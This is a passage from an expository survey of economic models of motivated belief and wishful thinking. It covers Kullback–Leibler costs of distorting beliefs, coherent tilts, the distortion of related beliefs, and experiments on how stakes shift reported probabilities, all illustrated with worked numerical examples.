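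The argument implies that some optimism is worthwhile whenever a person can adjust her action smoothly and starts from the best action. It doesn't apply to the worker's all-or-nothing decision about safety equipment, where a tiny change in belief at the 6 percent threshold causes a large loss.

Brunnermeier and Parker's theory predicts that investors will either put more into a risky asset than accurate beliefs would justify or bet in the opposite direction. It also predicts that they will like lottery-like assets, which have a small chance of a very large return, even if these lose money on average. In one example, identical investors can buy or bet against an asset that has a 75 percent chance of doing well. In equilibrium, 78 percent of them put the chance at 82 percent and buy, while the other 22 percent put it at 38 percent and bet against it. Both beliefs give the same well-being, so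 investors with the same information and tastes disagree.

### What happens when there is nothing left to decide

In the optimal expectations model, optimism does harm only by causing bad decisions, so it matters when people form their beliefs. In *Priors and Desires*, Mayraz (2008) gives the example of someone deciding whether to hire a tent for a wedding reception. If she forms her beliefs about the weather before deciding, optimism could leave her guests in the rain, so she may stay close to the truth. If she forms them after hiring the tent, she has no more decisions to make and can be completely sure of sunshine.

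A study by Robert Knox and James Inkster that Caplin and Leahy cite offers some evidence for such a shift. Racegoers who had just bet rated their horse's chances more highly than those queuing to bet did. But this doesn't show that their beliefs had become costless, because placing the bet also gave them a stake in the horse and a past choice to justify, and either could have had the same effect.

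People seem unlikely to become certain of good news every time they have made a decision. Brunnermeier and Parker accept that beliefs may be hard to move far from reality for other reasons, and say their model could include a penalty for larger distortions. Other economists have made such a penalty central to the theory.

### Charging for distance from the truth

Anat Bracha and Donald Brown (2012) proposed a model in which people choose beliefs to make their prospects look as good as possible, minus a cost that rises smoothly as those beliefs move away from a starting point. They allowed for a wide range of cost functions. Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, chose a particular one, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measures how far one set of probabilities, q, is from another, p:

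D(q‖p) = Σ q(ω) ln[q(ω)/p(ω)]

The divergence is the average, weighted by the chosen probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen probability to the true one in each possible state ω. It is zero when the chosen and true probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Statisticians use it to describe how easily data would distinguish one theory from another, so it is a natural measure of how hard it is to keep a false belief despite experience.

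The person chooses q to maximise

Σ q(ω)u(ω) − (1/K) D(q‖p)

where u(ω) is her utility in state ω and K measures how easily she can distort her beliefs. If K is close to zero, she believes the truth. If K is very large, she can believe almost anything that isn't impossible.

To find her best belief, suppose she moves a little probability from a bad state B to a good state G. For each unit she moves, her expected utility rises by u(G) − u(B), and the cost rises by

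(1/K) { ln[q(G)/p(G)] − ln[q(B)/p(B)] }

At the best belief these must be equal. Rearranging gives

q(G)/q(B) = [p(G)/p(B)] × exp{K[u(G) − u(B)]}

This has the same form as Bayes' rule. The true odds take the place of the prior odds, and the exponential term takes the place of the likelihood ratio, so the person treats the fact that she would like something to be true as if it were evidence that it is. The same condition holds for every pair of states, so

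q(ω) = p(ω) exp[Ku(ω)] / Σ p(ω′) exp[Ku(ω′)]

The chosen belief is therefore a tilted posterior, in which each state's probability is multiplied by a weight that increases with how much the person likes that state, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a job applicant has a 30 percent chance of getting a post, and her utility will be 1 higher if she gets it. The true odds are 3 to 7. If K is 0.5, she multiplies them by exp(0.5), or 1.65, and puts her chance at 41 percent. If K is 1, she multiplies them by 2.72 and puts it at 54 percent. The next table shows her beliefs for other true probabilities.

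| True probability | Belief if K = 0.5 | Belief if K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 15% | 23% |
| 30% | 41% | 54% |
| 50% | 62% | 73% |
| 90% | 94% | 96% |
| 99% | 99.4% | 99.6% |

The distortion is greatest when the good outcome is somewhat less likely than the bad one. It is small when the good outcome is nearly certain, because there is little room for optimism, and when it is very unlikely, because a large distortion would be very hard to defend. Caplin and Leahy therefore expect wishful thinking mainly where experience is a poor guide, as in planning for retirement or valuing a house.

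They also use the model to explain procrastination. A task costs a person 1 if she does it today. If she waits, it costs 0.5 if she is free tomorrow, or 2 if she is busy and has to do it later. She is equally likely to be free or busy, so the expected cost of waiting is 1.25 and she should do the task now. But with K equal to 1, she persuades herself that she has an 82 percent chance of being free, which lowers the expected cost of waiting to 0.77. Distorting her belief costs another 0.22, but the total of 0.99 is below 1, so she waits. She puts the task off even without present bias, because she overestimates her chance of being free tomorrow.

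In a second version, people distort their reading of each new piece of evidence instead of their final belief. They then combine this reading with their prior by Bayes' rule, so they see themselves as reasoning correctly. Caplin and Leahy show that this version can produce confirmation bias and make the beliefs of people with different priors move further apart after they see the same evidence.

### The same beliefs without a cost

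Mayraz derived the same formula for beliefs without assuming that distorting them has a cost. He instead made assumptions about how payoffs affect beliefs, including that adding the same amount to every payoff leaves beliefs unchanged. In his model K can also be negative, which makes a person pessimistic. Pessimism is hard to explain in the other models, where people choose beliefs because they enjoy them.

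The models use the same formula for beliefs but can predict different choices. Mayraz's decision maker considers a plan, forms the beliefs that go with it, and sticks to the plan if it still looks best. Suppose she can have a picnic, worth 1 if it is sunny and −1 if it rains, or stay at home, worth 0. The true chance of sunshine is 40 percent and K is 1. If she plans to stay at home, she has no stake in the weather, believes the true 40 percent, and can stick to that plan. If she plans a picnic, she becomes 83 percent sure of sunshine and can stick to that plan too.

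A pessimist may be unable to settle on a plan. Suppose the true chance of sunshine is 60 percent and K is −1. While she plans to stay at home, a picnic looks attractive. Once she plans a picnic, she thinks the chance of sunshine is only 17 percent and would rather stay at home. Mayraz suggests this may be related to the trouble people with depression have making decisions.

The models also differ in their predictions about punishment. Suppose a thief gains 1 if he escapes and loses 1 if he is caught, with equal probability. In Mayraz's model with K equal to 1, he puts his chance of escape at 88 percent and expects a gain of 0.76. Tripling the penalty gives him more reason to believe he will escape, so he raises his estimate to 98 percent and expects a gain of 0.93. The harsher penalty therefore makes crime more attractive to him. Akerlof and Dickens had already considered how dissonance might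 alter the effect of harsher penalties, and Dickens developed the idea in *Crime and Punishment Again* (1986).

In Caplin and Leahy's model, the thief has the same beliefs but also counts the cost of distorting them. The crime is worth 0.43 to him with the lighter penalty and about 0.33 with the harsher one, so the penalty still deters him. Observing whether he steals could separate the two models here, but measuring beliefs alone could not.

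### Free distortion up to a limit

Burgh and Melo (2025), in *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking*, assume a very different cost. A person can raise the probability she assigns to any outcome at no cost, up to a limit of 1/(1−α) times the true probability. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how optimistic she is.

Since distortion within the limit carries no penalty, she distorts her beliefs as much as the limit allows. She moves probability to the best outcomes until each reaches its maximum, and gives the worst outcomes a probability of zero. She therefore considers only the best (1−α) share of what could happen. For example, suppose a novelist's book is equally likely to sell 0, 10, 20 or 100 thousand copies. If α is 0.5, she believes that it will sell either 20 or 100 thousand, with equal probability. She expects sales of 60 thousand, when the true average is 32.5 thousand.

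Under a Kullback–Leibler cost, by contrast, she would think poor sales less likely than they are but never impossible, so enough bad evidence would eventually persuade her. If she instead gave poor sales a probability of zero and then updated by Bayes' rule, no amount of evidence could raise it.

Whether people distort their beliefs more when they care more also depends on which of the two costs the model uses. The next table shows the probability that a person with no decision to make would assign to a good outcome whose true probability is 30 percent.

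| Utility gap between good and bad outcomes | Optimal expectations | Kullback–Leibler cost (K = 1) | Free up to a limit (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 41% | 60% |
| 1 | 100% | 54% | 60% |
| 2 | 100% | 76% | 60% |

The size of the stake matters here only because of the Kullback–Leibler cost. In Burgh and Melo's model, a person needs to know only which outcomes are better, not by how much.

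Optimal expectations predicts that people distort their beliefs less when mistaken decisions would do them more harm. Brunnermeier and Parker point to experiments in which people gave especially optimistic probabilities when their answers didn't affect their payoffs. Caplin and Leahy's model lacks this safeguard because the person judges her actions by her distorted beliefs. Paying her for correct answers could even make her more overconfident. If she has a 60 percent chance of having answered a question correctly, and the prize for a correct answer is worth 1 to her, she will put the chance at 80 percent when K is 1.

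### A simpler model, but no account of how it happens

Models of chosen beliefs are much easier to use than the memory game. With a Kullback–Leibler cost, the value of any action is

V = (1/K) ln Σ p(ω) exp[Ku(ω)]

For any number of states, an economist can work out the chosen beliefs from the true probabilities and one extra number, K, and then compare actions. The economist doesn't need to ask what one self expects of another, and fewer cases arise in which both honesty and denial are possible. *Coherent Distorted Beliefs* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and Raymond, 2023) shows that this cost also corresponds exactly to distortions that multiply each state's probability by a fixed weight, which makes the beliefs easy to update with new information.

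But the same formula describes someone who has accurate beliefs and enjoys taking risks. Caplin and Leahy accept that we could not tell from her choices which of the two she was, and suggest collecting data on beliefs as well.

The models also don't explain how a person comes to hold a false belief, or why she doesn't notice. In the memory game, she has lost the evidence that would correct her. In these models, someone who knew the formula could reverse it. If the job applicant realised that she always multiplied her odds by 2.72, she could divide them by the same number and get back to 30 percent.

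Brunnermeier and Parker reply that the process is unconscious and people don't know their beliefs may be biased. They suggest that people may begin with an optimistic impression and examine it more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences, though they call this speculative. Caplin and Leahy instead answer that a wishful thinker may know what an impartial expert would say, but she also knows that experts are sometimes wrong, and finds it easier to disagree with them a little than a lot. They leave open whether she does this through selective memory, selective attention or some other means.

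Bénabou and Tirole argue that however people distort their beliefs, the method must not be too obvious to them. They add that a weak excuse may be enough, and cite experiments in which subjects used very weak excuses to justify dishonesty or to avoid learning that they had harmed others.

Awareness affects what the theories predict for a whole population. In the memory game, people who correct fully have beliefs that are right on average, but if people can choose their beliefs, all of them can be too optimistic at once. A hundred applicants like the one above would expect 54 jobs in total and get about 30.

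In the earlier models of Akerlof and Dickens and of Brunnermeier and Parker, a person uses the true probabilities to choose her beliefs, then uses those beliefs to choose her actions. Caplin and Leahy also object that it is hard to see how she could keep switching between the two throughout her life. Brunnermeier and Parker avoid this problem by fixing her beliefs at the start. Caplin and Leahy avoid it by using the true probabilities only to measure the cost of distorting beliefs, but they admit that this leaves out an important cost, the harm done by bad decisions.

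### An unused option can change the choice

The optimal expectations model doesn't guarantee that a person's choices will reveal the consistent ranking economists usually expect. With a consistent ranking, someone who prefers tea to coffee wouldn't switch to coffee just because she was also offered lemonade.

Suppose a farmer can rent out her field for a guaranteed 7 or plant wheat, which is worth 10 in a good season and 0 in a bad one. The two seasons are equally likely, and anticipation and outcomes count equally in her well-being. Her best plan is to plant wheat and believe that a good season is certain. Her well-being is then ½ × 10 from anticipation plus ½ × 5 from the average outcome, or 7.5, compared with 7 from renting.

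Now she gets a third option, a delicate crop worth 13 in a good season and −12 in a bad one. If she were certain of a good season, she would plant it instead of wheat, and her well-being would be only 6.75. To stay with wheat, she would have to keep her confidence at 80 percent or below, which would give her 6.5. Her best belief is now one that makes her rent out the field. The delicate crop has changed her choice between wheat and rent even though she doesn't plant it, because confidence above 80 percent would now lead her to plant it.

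How much this matters depends on what one wants from a model. Spiegler (2008), in *On two points of view regarding revealed preference and behavioral economics*, discusses two responses to models that break the usual link between choice and preference. One treats the link as a test that a good model should pass, while the other sets it aside when there is strong psychological evidence for the model. On the second view, the farmer's behaviour might even be a useful prediction, since people do sometimes avoid temptation by keeping their hopes down. But an economist could not infer from her choice of rent that she would choose it over wheat if those were the only options.

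### Can these models explain refusing information?

People also refuse medical information about diseases other than Huntington's. Eliaz and Spiegler cite a study by Caryn Lerman and colleagues in which 46 percent of subjects who had given blood for a genetic test declined to learn whether they were susceptible to breast cancer.

Eliaz and Spiegler show that if people update by Bayes' rule, anticipatory utility explains less than it seems to. They consider a patient who wants accurate tests when she is fairly sure she is healthy but avoids them when she is fairly sure she is ill. No fixed relationship between her beliefs and her feelings can produce this pattern.

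To see why, let u(x) be how she feels when she believes she is healthy with probability x, and draw a straight line from u(0) to u(1). Suppose she is nearly sure that she is healthy. A conclusive test would move her belief to 0 or 1. A weaker test might move it to 1 if the result were good but only down to 0.5 if it were bad. If she prefers the conclusive test, u(0.5) must lie below the line. Now suppose she is nearly sure that she is ill, and a weaker test would either confirm this or raise her belief to 0.5. If she prefers this test to the conclusive one, u(0.5) must lie above the line. It can't lie both below and above the line, and the same argument applies to every other belief between 0 and 1.

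They also show that a Bayesian's choice of tests can't reveal which belief she hopes to hold. Suppose one patient's feelings are given by x², where x is the probability she assigns to being healthy, and another's are given by x² − 3x. The first is happier the more confident she is of being healthy, while the second is happier the more confident she is of being ill. They would still rank every possible test in the same order. A Bayesian's average posterior must equal her prior, so the expected value of −3x is the same whichever test she takes.

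Eliaz and Spiegler exclude direct choice of beliefs, so their results don't count against the models in this section. They see three ways to avoid the problem they identify: dropping the assumption that people maximise average utility, letting feelings depend on the prior as well as the posterior, or giving up Bayesian updating. They favour the third, and models of chosen belief are one way to do it.

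However, optimal expectations does not explain why people fear a test. Once a person's beliefs are fixed, she values information as an ordinary Bayesian would, so a free test can't look harmful to her. She might not bother with it if she were sure she was healthy, but most of the people who avoided the Huntington's test can't have been, given their own estimates of their risk.

In the model, a person may refuse a medical test if the process that selects her beliefs also decides whether she takes it. Suppose she has a 30 percent chance of being healthy, being healthy is worth 1, and she has no other decisions to make. Without the test, she can be certain that she is healthy, and her well-being is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.65. If she takes a conclusive test, she must believe the result, and her well-being averages 0.30.

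Caplin and Leahy suggest that their wishful thinkers may also prefer to remain ignorant, since uncertainty leaves room for optimism. With K equal to 1, the same person would believe she had a 54 percent chance of being healthy. After subtracting 0.12 for the cost of distortion, her prospects would be worth 0.42, again more than the 0.30 she would get on average from finding out. But this assumes she is realistic about what the test will show. If she could be optimistic about the result in advance, at the same cost, taking the test would also be worth 0.42 and she would have no reason to refuse it.

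## Updating rules that tilt beliefs towards preferred states

Caplin and Leahy derived a tilted posterior by assuming a penalty for distorting beliefs. Other theorists start from the tilted posterior and ask which ways of tilting beliefs are consistent, and which choices would reveal that a person was tilting them.

### Beliefs that follow what a person owns

In *Twisting the truth*, Kovach (2020) assumes that people are optimistic about their endowment, meaning whatever they already have, such as shares, a job or an insurance policy. For example, someone who inherits shares in an oil company comes to think that strict climate rules are less likely.

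Let p(s) be the probability she would give to state s if she had no endowment, and let u(s) be the utility of her endowment in that state. Her tilted belief is

tilted probability of s = p(s) v(u(s)) / Σ p(s′) v(u(s′))

where v is a positive function that rises with utility. If she has already received some evidence, p(s) is her Bayesian posterior.

Suppose her shares are equally likely to end up worth 30, 20 or 10, and v gives these outcomes weights of 3, 2 and 1. She then believes their probabilities are 50, 33 and 17 percent. The exponential tilt is a special case of this rule. In the general version, v can also be flat over ordinary outcomes and rise only for extreme ones, so that a person distorts her beliefs only when something very good or very bad could happen.

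Kovach shows that a person follows this rule exactly when her choices satisfy three axioms. First, for any given endowment, she chooses like an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, so anything unusual about her must come from her beliefs. Second, if without the endowment she would choose a bet that pays off when the endowment does well over one that pays off when it does badly, receiving the endowment can't make her switch. Kovach calls this axiom Wishful Thinking. Third, the relative odds she assigns to two states depend only on what the endowment is worth in those two states. If the worst outcome for the shares fell from 10 to 0, she would still think that 30 was one and a half times as likely as 20.

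The second condition suggests looking for choices that change when a person acquires a stake in the outcome. Suppose the heiress preferred an electric car to a petrol one before she inherited the shares, and now prefers the petrol car. A cautious investor would have more reason than before to buy the electric car, because it would be most useful under the strict climate rules that would hurt her shares. A switch to petrol therefore suggests that her beliefs have changed. To measure the tilt, though, an economist also has to know what she would have chosen without the shares.

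The agent's beliefs depend on what she owns and not on what she could choose, so offering her an extra option doesn't change them, although it can in the optimal expectations model.

Kovach applies the rule to trade between two investors. One owns 80 percent of an asset that pays off only in state A and 20 percent of an asset that pays off only in state B. The other owns the rest. The states are equally likely and both investors are risk-averse, with logarithmic utility from consumption, so they should trade until each holds half of each asset. The next table shows the effect of strengthening the tilt, measured by α.

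| Strength of the tilt (α) | First investor's belief in state A | Her share of asset A after trading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% (no trade) |
| 2 | 94% | 94% |

The two investors make opposite mistakes, so prices are the same as they would be if everyone had accurate beliefs. An economist could not detect the mistakes from prices alone. The results assume that beliefs respond to what people owned at the start. If beliefs adjusted at once to each new holding, investors with α above 1 would keep trading towards more extreme positions, which Kovach considers implausible.

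The rule also explains why people may ask more for something they own than they would pay for it. Suppose a lottery ticket has an even chance of paying 10, and owning it multiplies the odds a person assigns to winning by 1.5. A buyer who doesn't mind risk will pay 5, but an owner will want 6. There should be no gap for a coffee mug, whose value isn't in doubt. Kovach cites experiments by Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler that found a gap for lotteries but not for mugs. Other experimenters have found a gap for mugs too, which a tilt in beliefs can't explain.

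Kovach also describes a simpler rule, in which a person moves a fixed fraction of the way from her neutral belief towards certainty that the best outcome will happen. With a fraction of one quarter, the heiress would assign her three outcomes probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 percent. The two rules treat the best outcome alike in this example, but they give different results when new evidence arrives.

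### When the order of learning and distorting makes no difference

Chambers and colleagues call a distortion of beliefs coherent if a person ends up with the same belief whether she applies it before or after learning something.

Suppose a good outcome has a true probability of 50 percent. When forming a belief, one person doubles the odds and another moves the probability a third of the way towards certainty, so both start with a belief of 67 percent. Bad news then arrives with a likelihood ratio of 1/4.

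| Rule | Distort, then learn | Learn, then distort |
|---|---|---|
| Double the odds | 33% | 33% |
| Move a third of the way towards certainty | 33% | 47% |

The first rule is coherent because the order in which you multiply odds doesn't matter. The second rule is incoherent. If someone following it were offered a ticket for 40 that paid 100 in the good outcome, she would buy it or turn it down depending on when she had heard the same news. Burgh and Melo's rule, which lets people raise probabilities without penalty up to a limit, is also incoherent.

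Chambers and colleagues give two reasons to care about coherence. The first is that an incoherent person could notice that her conclusions depended on when she received her information, and so realise that something was wrong with them. The second is that researchers rarely know whether someone received private information before or after distorting her beliefs, and they don't need to know if her updating rule is coherent.

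This requirement turns out to be very restrictive. When there are at least three states, and news consists of ruling some of them out, the only smooth rules that satisfy it have the form

distorted odds = (ratio of the states' weights) × (true odds)^a

provided that the person never treats a possible state as impossible, or the reverse. Each state has a fixed weight, and the power a is the same for all of them. If a is 1, the rule is a pure tilt. If the weights are equal and a is below 1, the person has no favourite state but thinks that all probabilities are closer to each other than they really are.

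Most news makes some states more likely without ruling any out. For such news, coherence requires the same power on the prior and on the likelihood ratio, so c and d in Benjamin's formula are equal. A person who neglects base rates must therefore underreact to evidence to the same degree. Chambers and colleagues add a natural condition, that the person's distorted probabilities of the signals in each state must still sum to one. The power must then be 1, which means she can still favour some states over others but has to take every piece of news at its true strength.

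Caplin and Leahy's second model, in which people distort their reading of each signal, therefore fails this stricter test. Bénabou and Tirole's model of a forgetful Self 0 is outside the framework, in which each signal's probability is distorted separately. Neither model is wrong for that reason, because real biases may not be coherent.

**The link to costs.** Chambers and colleagues also show which costs lead to coherent distortions. Suppose a person chooses her beliefs q to maximise her expected utility minus

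(1/K) Σ q(ω) [ln q(ω) − Λ ln p(ω)]

When Λ is 1, this is the ordinary Kullback–Leibler cost. When Λ is below 1, departing from the true probabilities p matters less. The best choice is

q(ω) ∝ p(ω)^Λ exp[Ku(ω)]

which is the coherent rule again, with Λ as the power and exp[Ku(ω)] as the weights. The result also works in reverse: for any coherent rule, there are utilities and a cost of this kind that would produce it.

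The reverse result means that an economist can describe any set of fixed weights as wishful thinking by choosing suitable utilities. But someone might overweight plane crashes because they are vivid, without hoping for one. A researcher could easily measure her weights by telling her that all the states are equally likely and asking what she believes. To call the weights motivated, the researcher also needs separate evidence of what the person wants.

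### Why responses to good and bad news can't reveal a pure tilt

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. For a person with a pure tilt, let b be the logarithm of the ratio between the weights on the good and bad states. Before any news, she reports

log odds = log prior odds + b

After a signal, she reports

log odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + b

The difference between her two reports is the log likelihood ratio, as for a Bayesian, because her wishes add the same constant to both and it cancels out. She is always too optimistic, but she updates by the right amount. If the power a isn't 1, she updates by a times the right amount, for both good and bad news. A coherent bias can therefore make people underreact to news, but it can't make them respond more to good news than to bad.

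In the next table, good news has a likelihood ratio of 4 and bad news a ratio of 1/4. The last person has no tilt but gives bad news only half its proper weight in log odds.

| Person | Belief before | After good news | After bad news | Change in log odds (good / bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 50% | 80% | 20% | +1.39 / −1.39 |
| Pure tilt (doubles the odds) | 67% | 89% | 33% | +1.39 / −1.39 |
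| Discounts bad news | 50% | 80% | 33% | +1.39 / −0.69 |

The last two people hold the same belief after bad news, so only their earlier beliefs distinguish them. Their beliefs diverge as more news arrives. After ten pieces of good news and ten of bad, the tilted person is back at 67 percent, while the one who discounts bad news is 99.9 percent sure of the good outcome. A person who ignored all bad news would become sure even faster.

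Chambers and colleagues compare a pure tilt to a private signal. The tilted person in the table acts as if she had once received good news with a likelihood ratio of 2. Like any single piece of evidence, this news matters less as more evidence arrives.

Whether a test can detect a tilt therefore depends on how the experimenter runs it. If the experimenter measures changes in percentage points, the tilted person's belief rises by 22 after good news and falls by 33 after bad. She seems to overreact to bad news, but only because she started higher. The experimenter can make the opposite mistake by telling her that the prior is 50 percent and not asking what she believes. Her belief then seems to rise by 39 points after good news and fall by 17 after bad, which looks like asymmetric updating in favour of good news.

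The result also requires her to tilt her beliefs only once. If she treated her tilted belief as the truth and tilted it again after each signal, the constant would no longer cancel, and she would respond more to good news than to bad. Chambers and colleagues show that repeated pure tilts eventually make a person certain of whichever possible state she gives the most weight.

A more direct way to detect a pure tilt is to randomly assign people opposite stakes. If the tilt is pure, the two groups' beliefs should differ by the same amount in log odds before and after any news.

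### How one wish distorts other beliefs

People often have no preference about the answer to one question but a strong preference about the answer to a related one. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little, 2019) gives the example of a newspaper that reports a politician's misconduct. A reader who likes the politician has no reason in itself to care whether the newspaper is biased, but believing that it is lets him keep thinking well of the politician.

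In Little's model, a person reaches the conclusion that maximises

log(posterior density of the conclusion) + value of holding it

The first term measures how plausible the conclusion is, and the second measures how much the person would like it to be true. Maximising the sum of the two is the same as finding the peak of a posterior multiplied by an exponential weight. Little uses "core beliefs" for those a person cares about for their own sake, and "auxiliary beliefs" for the rest.

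Suppose the politician's performance is θ and the newspaper's bias against her is δ. The report's favourability is

s = θ − δ + noise

Before the report, all three terms on the right have an average of 0. Performance and bias each have a variance of 4, and the noise has a variance of 2. The newspaper publishes a harsh report, with s = −5. By Bayes' rule, a neutral reader estimates performance at −2 and bias at 2, and attributes the remaining −1 to noise. After the report, performance and bias are correlated, because if the politician did better than the neutral estimate, the newspaper was probably more biased. The variance of θ is now 2.4, and its covariance with δ is 1.6.

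Little shows that if the reader gains m for each extra point of performance he believes in, he shifts his beliefs as follows:

shift in θ = m × variance of θ

shift in δ = m × covariance of θ and δ

| Reader | Believed performance | Believed bias against the politician |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter (m = 0.5) | −0.8 | 2.8 |
| Neutral (m = 0) | −2 | 2 |
| Opponent (m = −0.5) | −3.2 | 1.2 |

The supporter and the opponent disagree about the newspaper, although neither cares about it. For each point by which they distort their view of the politician, they distort their view of the newspaper by two-thirds of a point (1.6/2.4). This fraction depends on how uncertain they initially were about the newspaper's bias. If the variance of that bias were only 0.5, the fraction would be one-fifth.

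Little uses the same reasoning to explain why members of advantaged groups sometimes believe that they face severe discrimination. Someone who has done badly but wants to think he is able will find that easier to believe if people like him have been held back. His false belief about discrimination is a by-product of that wish.

A reader may also be unsure how accurate a newspaper is, apart from any bias. Accurate reports leave less room for wishful conclusions, so Little's model predicts that strong partisans will tend to dismiss accurate sources. They may even trust inaccurate sources more, because those sources are more likely to produce reports as flattering as partisans would like.

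The supporter is hard to tell apart from an ordinary Bayesian. Before the report, his wish would already have raised his opinion of the politician from 0 to 2. A reader with no wishes who started with an estimate of 2 would also have ended up at −0.8 for performance and 2.8 for bias. Little warns that when researchers find that people's measured prior beliefs explain their reactions to news, those priors may themselves be the result of earlier wishes.

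### Competing explanations for one piece of evidence

The same evidence can support opposite conclusions, depending on how one explains it. For example, a company's heavy borrowing may be a sign of confidence or desperation. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, studies the effect of a tilt towards preferred states when people have to choose between such explanations.

In one of Qiao's experimental problems, a computer picks Urn X or Urn Y with equal probability, and takes the urn from one of two carts, also with equal probability. The participant sees the colour of one ball from that urn.

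| | Purple balls in Urn X | Purple balls in Urn Y | Overall chance of purple | Chance of X after a purple ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 70% | 25% | 47.5% | 74% |
| Cart B | 35% | 85% | 60% | 29% |

Each cart is an explanation of where the ball came from. After seeing a purple ball, a Bayesian weights the two carts by how well each predicted it and puts the chance of Urn X at 49 percent. Some people instead use only the explanation that fits best, Cart B, and put the chance at 29 percent.

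Suppose the participant wants the urn to be X. In Qiao's theory, she gives extra weight to X both when she draws conclusions within each cart and when she judges which cart fits better.

| Tilt (multiplies the odds of X by) | Averager's belief in X | Best-fit person's belief in X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no tilt) | 49% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 59% | 38% |
| 1.8 | 63% | 83% |

As the tilt increases, the averager's belief rises smoothly. The best-fit person's belief does too until the tilt reaches about 1.71, when Cart A starts to look like the better fit and her belief jumps from 41 to 83 percent.

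The same switch happens after an orange ball. A best-fit person without a tilt takes either colour as evidence against Urn X, but with a strong enough tilt she takes either colour as evidence for it. Like the accusers at the witch trials, she can tell before the draw which way the evidence will move her. The averager has only a pure tilt, so she still responds to each ball as a Bayesian would.

Qiao tested the theory on 193 students at Purdue University. Each student faced nine problems of this kind three times in each of two blocks, in random order. In one block they received 5 tokens in every round, whichever urn the computer had picked. In the other they received 25 tokens for Urn X and 5 for Urn Y, which gave them a reason to hope for X. The difference was worth about 13 cents. They could also win 80 tokens for an accurate guess, under a scoring rule that rewards honest reports.

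Qiao used only the answers from the equal-pay block to sort the students into types, then compared their answers in the two blocks.

| Type | Students | Rise in belief in X when X paid more (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Averagers | 132 | 0.5 |
| Best-fit | 33 | 8.4 |
| All students | 193 | 1.7 |

The total includes 28 students who mostly stayed at the prior. The averagers' rise could easily be due to chance, but the difference between them and the best-fit students is unlikely to be. When Qiao let the types differ in how error-prone they were, 63 students counted as best-fit, and the effect was 4.9 points for them and 0.1 for the averagers. Students who disliked risk had a reason to report less confidence in X, to insure against the lower payment, so the experiment may understate the distortion.

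The evidence that best-fit students switched explanations is weaker. In the problem above, seven students had been very close to the best-fit answers when the pay was equal, and six of them changed their answers sharply when X paid more. But the theory also predicts larger effects in problems where the two carts fit almost equally well, since a small tilt can then cause a switch. The estimated effects were larger in those problems, but the difference was not statistically significant.

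The averagers' rise of half a point from about 50 percent means they multiplied the odds by only about 1.02. Even in the problem where switching is easiest, a best-fit person who made no mistakes would need a tilt of 1.5 to switch. Mistakes in judging fit would let a smaller tilt change some close decisions, but a tilt of 1.02 would change very few. The best-fit students therefore seem to have had stronger wishes, or fewer defences against them, and not just a rule that magnified the same small bias.

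### Working out beliefs and tastes from choices

Economists usually prefer to infer people's beliefs and desires from their choices. Eliaz and Spiegler showed that this is difficult when people have feelings about their beliefs, because two Bayesians with opposite hopes can rank every test in the same order. Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, avoids this problem by dropping the assumption that people update by Bayes' rule. If a person's average posterior can differ from her prior, her hopes can affect which information she chooses.

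Salonia studies choices between "contingent menus", which later give a person a set of options that depends on the state of the world. For example, when an investor opens her banking app, she also learns something about the market from the amount she can withdraw. If she leaves the app closed, she learns nothing and can do nothing.

In the model, the investor knows that she will be tempted to distort what she learns. After learning it, she chooses the option that maximises a weighted average of her expected utility under the Bayesian posterior and her expected utility under the posterior she would prefer. Under a central axiom, she feels no temptation if one option is best under both posteriors.

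Suppose that after some news the Bayesian probability of a rising market is 50 percent, but the investor would like to believe it is 80 percent. If she gives her preferred belief a weight of one-third, she will act as if the probability were 60 percent. An investment that costs 55 and returns 100 in a rising market and nothing otherwise will then look attractive, although at the Bayesian probability it loses 5 on average.

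We can detect the distortion from her choices before the news arrives, but not from her decision to invest, because a Bayesian who honestly believed 60 percent would also invest. She foresees the mistake, so she would rather receive the news without the option of investing, whereas the Bayesian would never want to lose an option. Salonia proves that a full set of such choices would identify the person's prior, her tastes over outcomes and beliefs, her distorted posterior and the weight she gives it.

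Salonia suggests a similar test for charitable giving. People could choose whether to learn how much of a gift would reach the recipient, and whether to commit in advance to what they would give after each possible answer. Someone who wanted both the information and the commitment would show that she didn't trust herself to read the answer fairly.

The method depends on people foreseeing their own distortions, so it would miss anyone who was completely unaware of them. Salonia cites evidence that most people whose plans change over time are at least partly aware of it. But a person may know that she will put off her work without knowing that she will misjudge the news, and in many models of motivated belief, self-deception works only because people don't fully foresee it.

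### Making it costly to change one's mind

Caplin and Leahy measured the cost of a distorted belief by its distance from the truth. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, instead measure the cost of a new belief by its distance from the old one. They argue that changing one's mind takes mental effort and can also have social costs, as when a politician breaks with her party. In their account, people weigh these costs against the usefulness of the new belief.

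In a simple version of this idea, a person chooses her new beliefs to maximise

expected utility + w × expected log likelihood − κ × D(new beliefs‖old beliefs)

Here w is the weight she gives to fitting the evidence, κ is how costly it is for her to change her mind, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^(w/κ) × exp{[u(G) − u(B)]/κ}

If changing her belief is difficult (κ is above w), she responds too weakly to all evidence, even when she has no wishes about the answer. If she does have wishes, they tilt her belief again each time she updates, because she always starts from her latest belief. Suppose w equals κ and her wishes multiply the odds by 1.5. Good news with a likelihood ratio of 4 then multiplies her odds by 6, while equally strong bad news divides them by only 2.7. After one of each, her belief has risen from 50 to 69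 percent, whereas a person with a one-off tilt would be back where she started. Tests that compare responses to good and bad news could therefore detect this bias.

Hyland and Albarracin's simulations show that costs of this kind could produce behaviour resembling confirmation bias and attitude polarisation, but they don't measure how large the costs are in real people.

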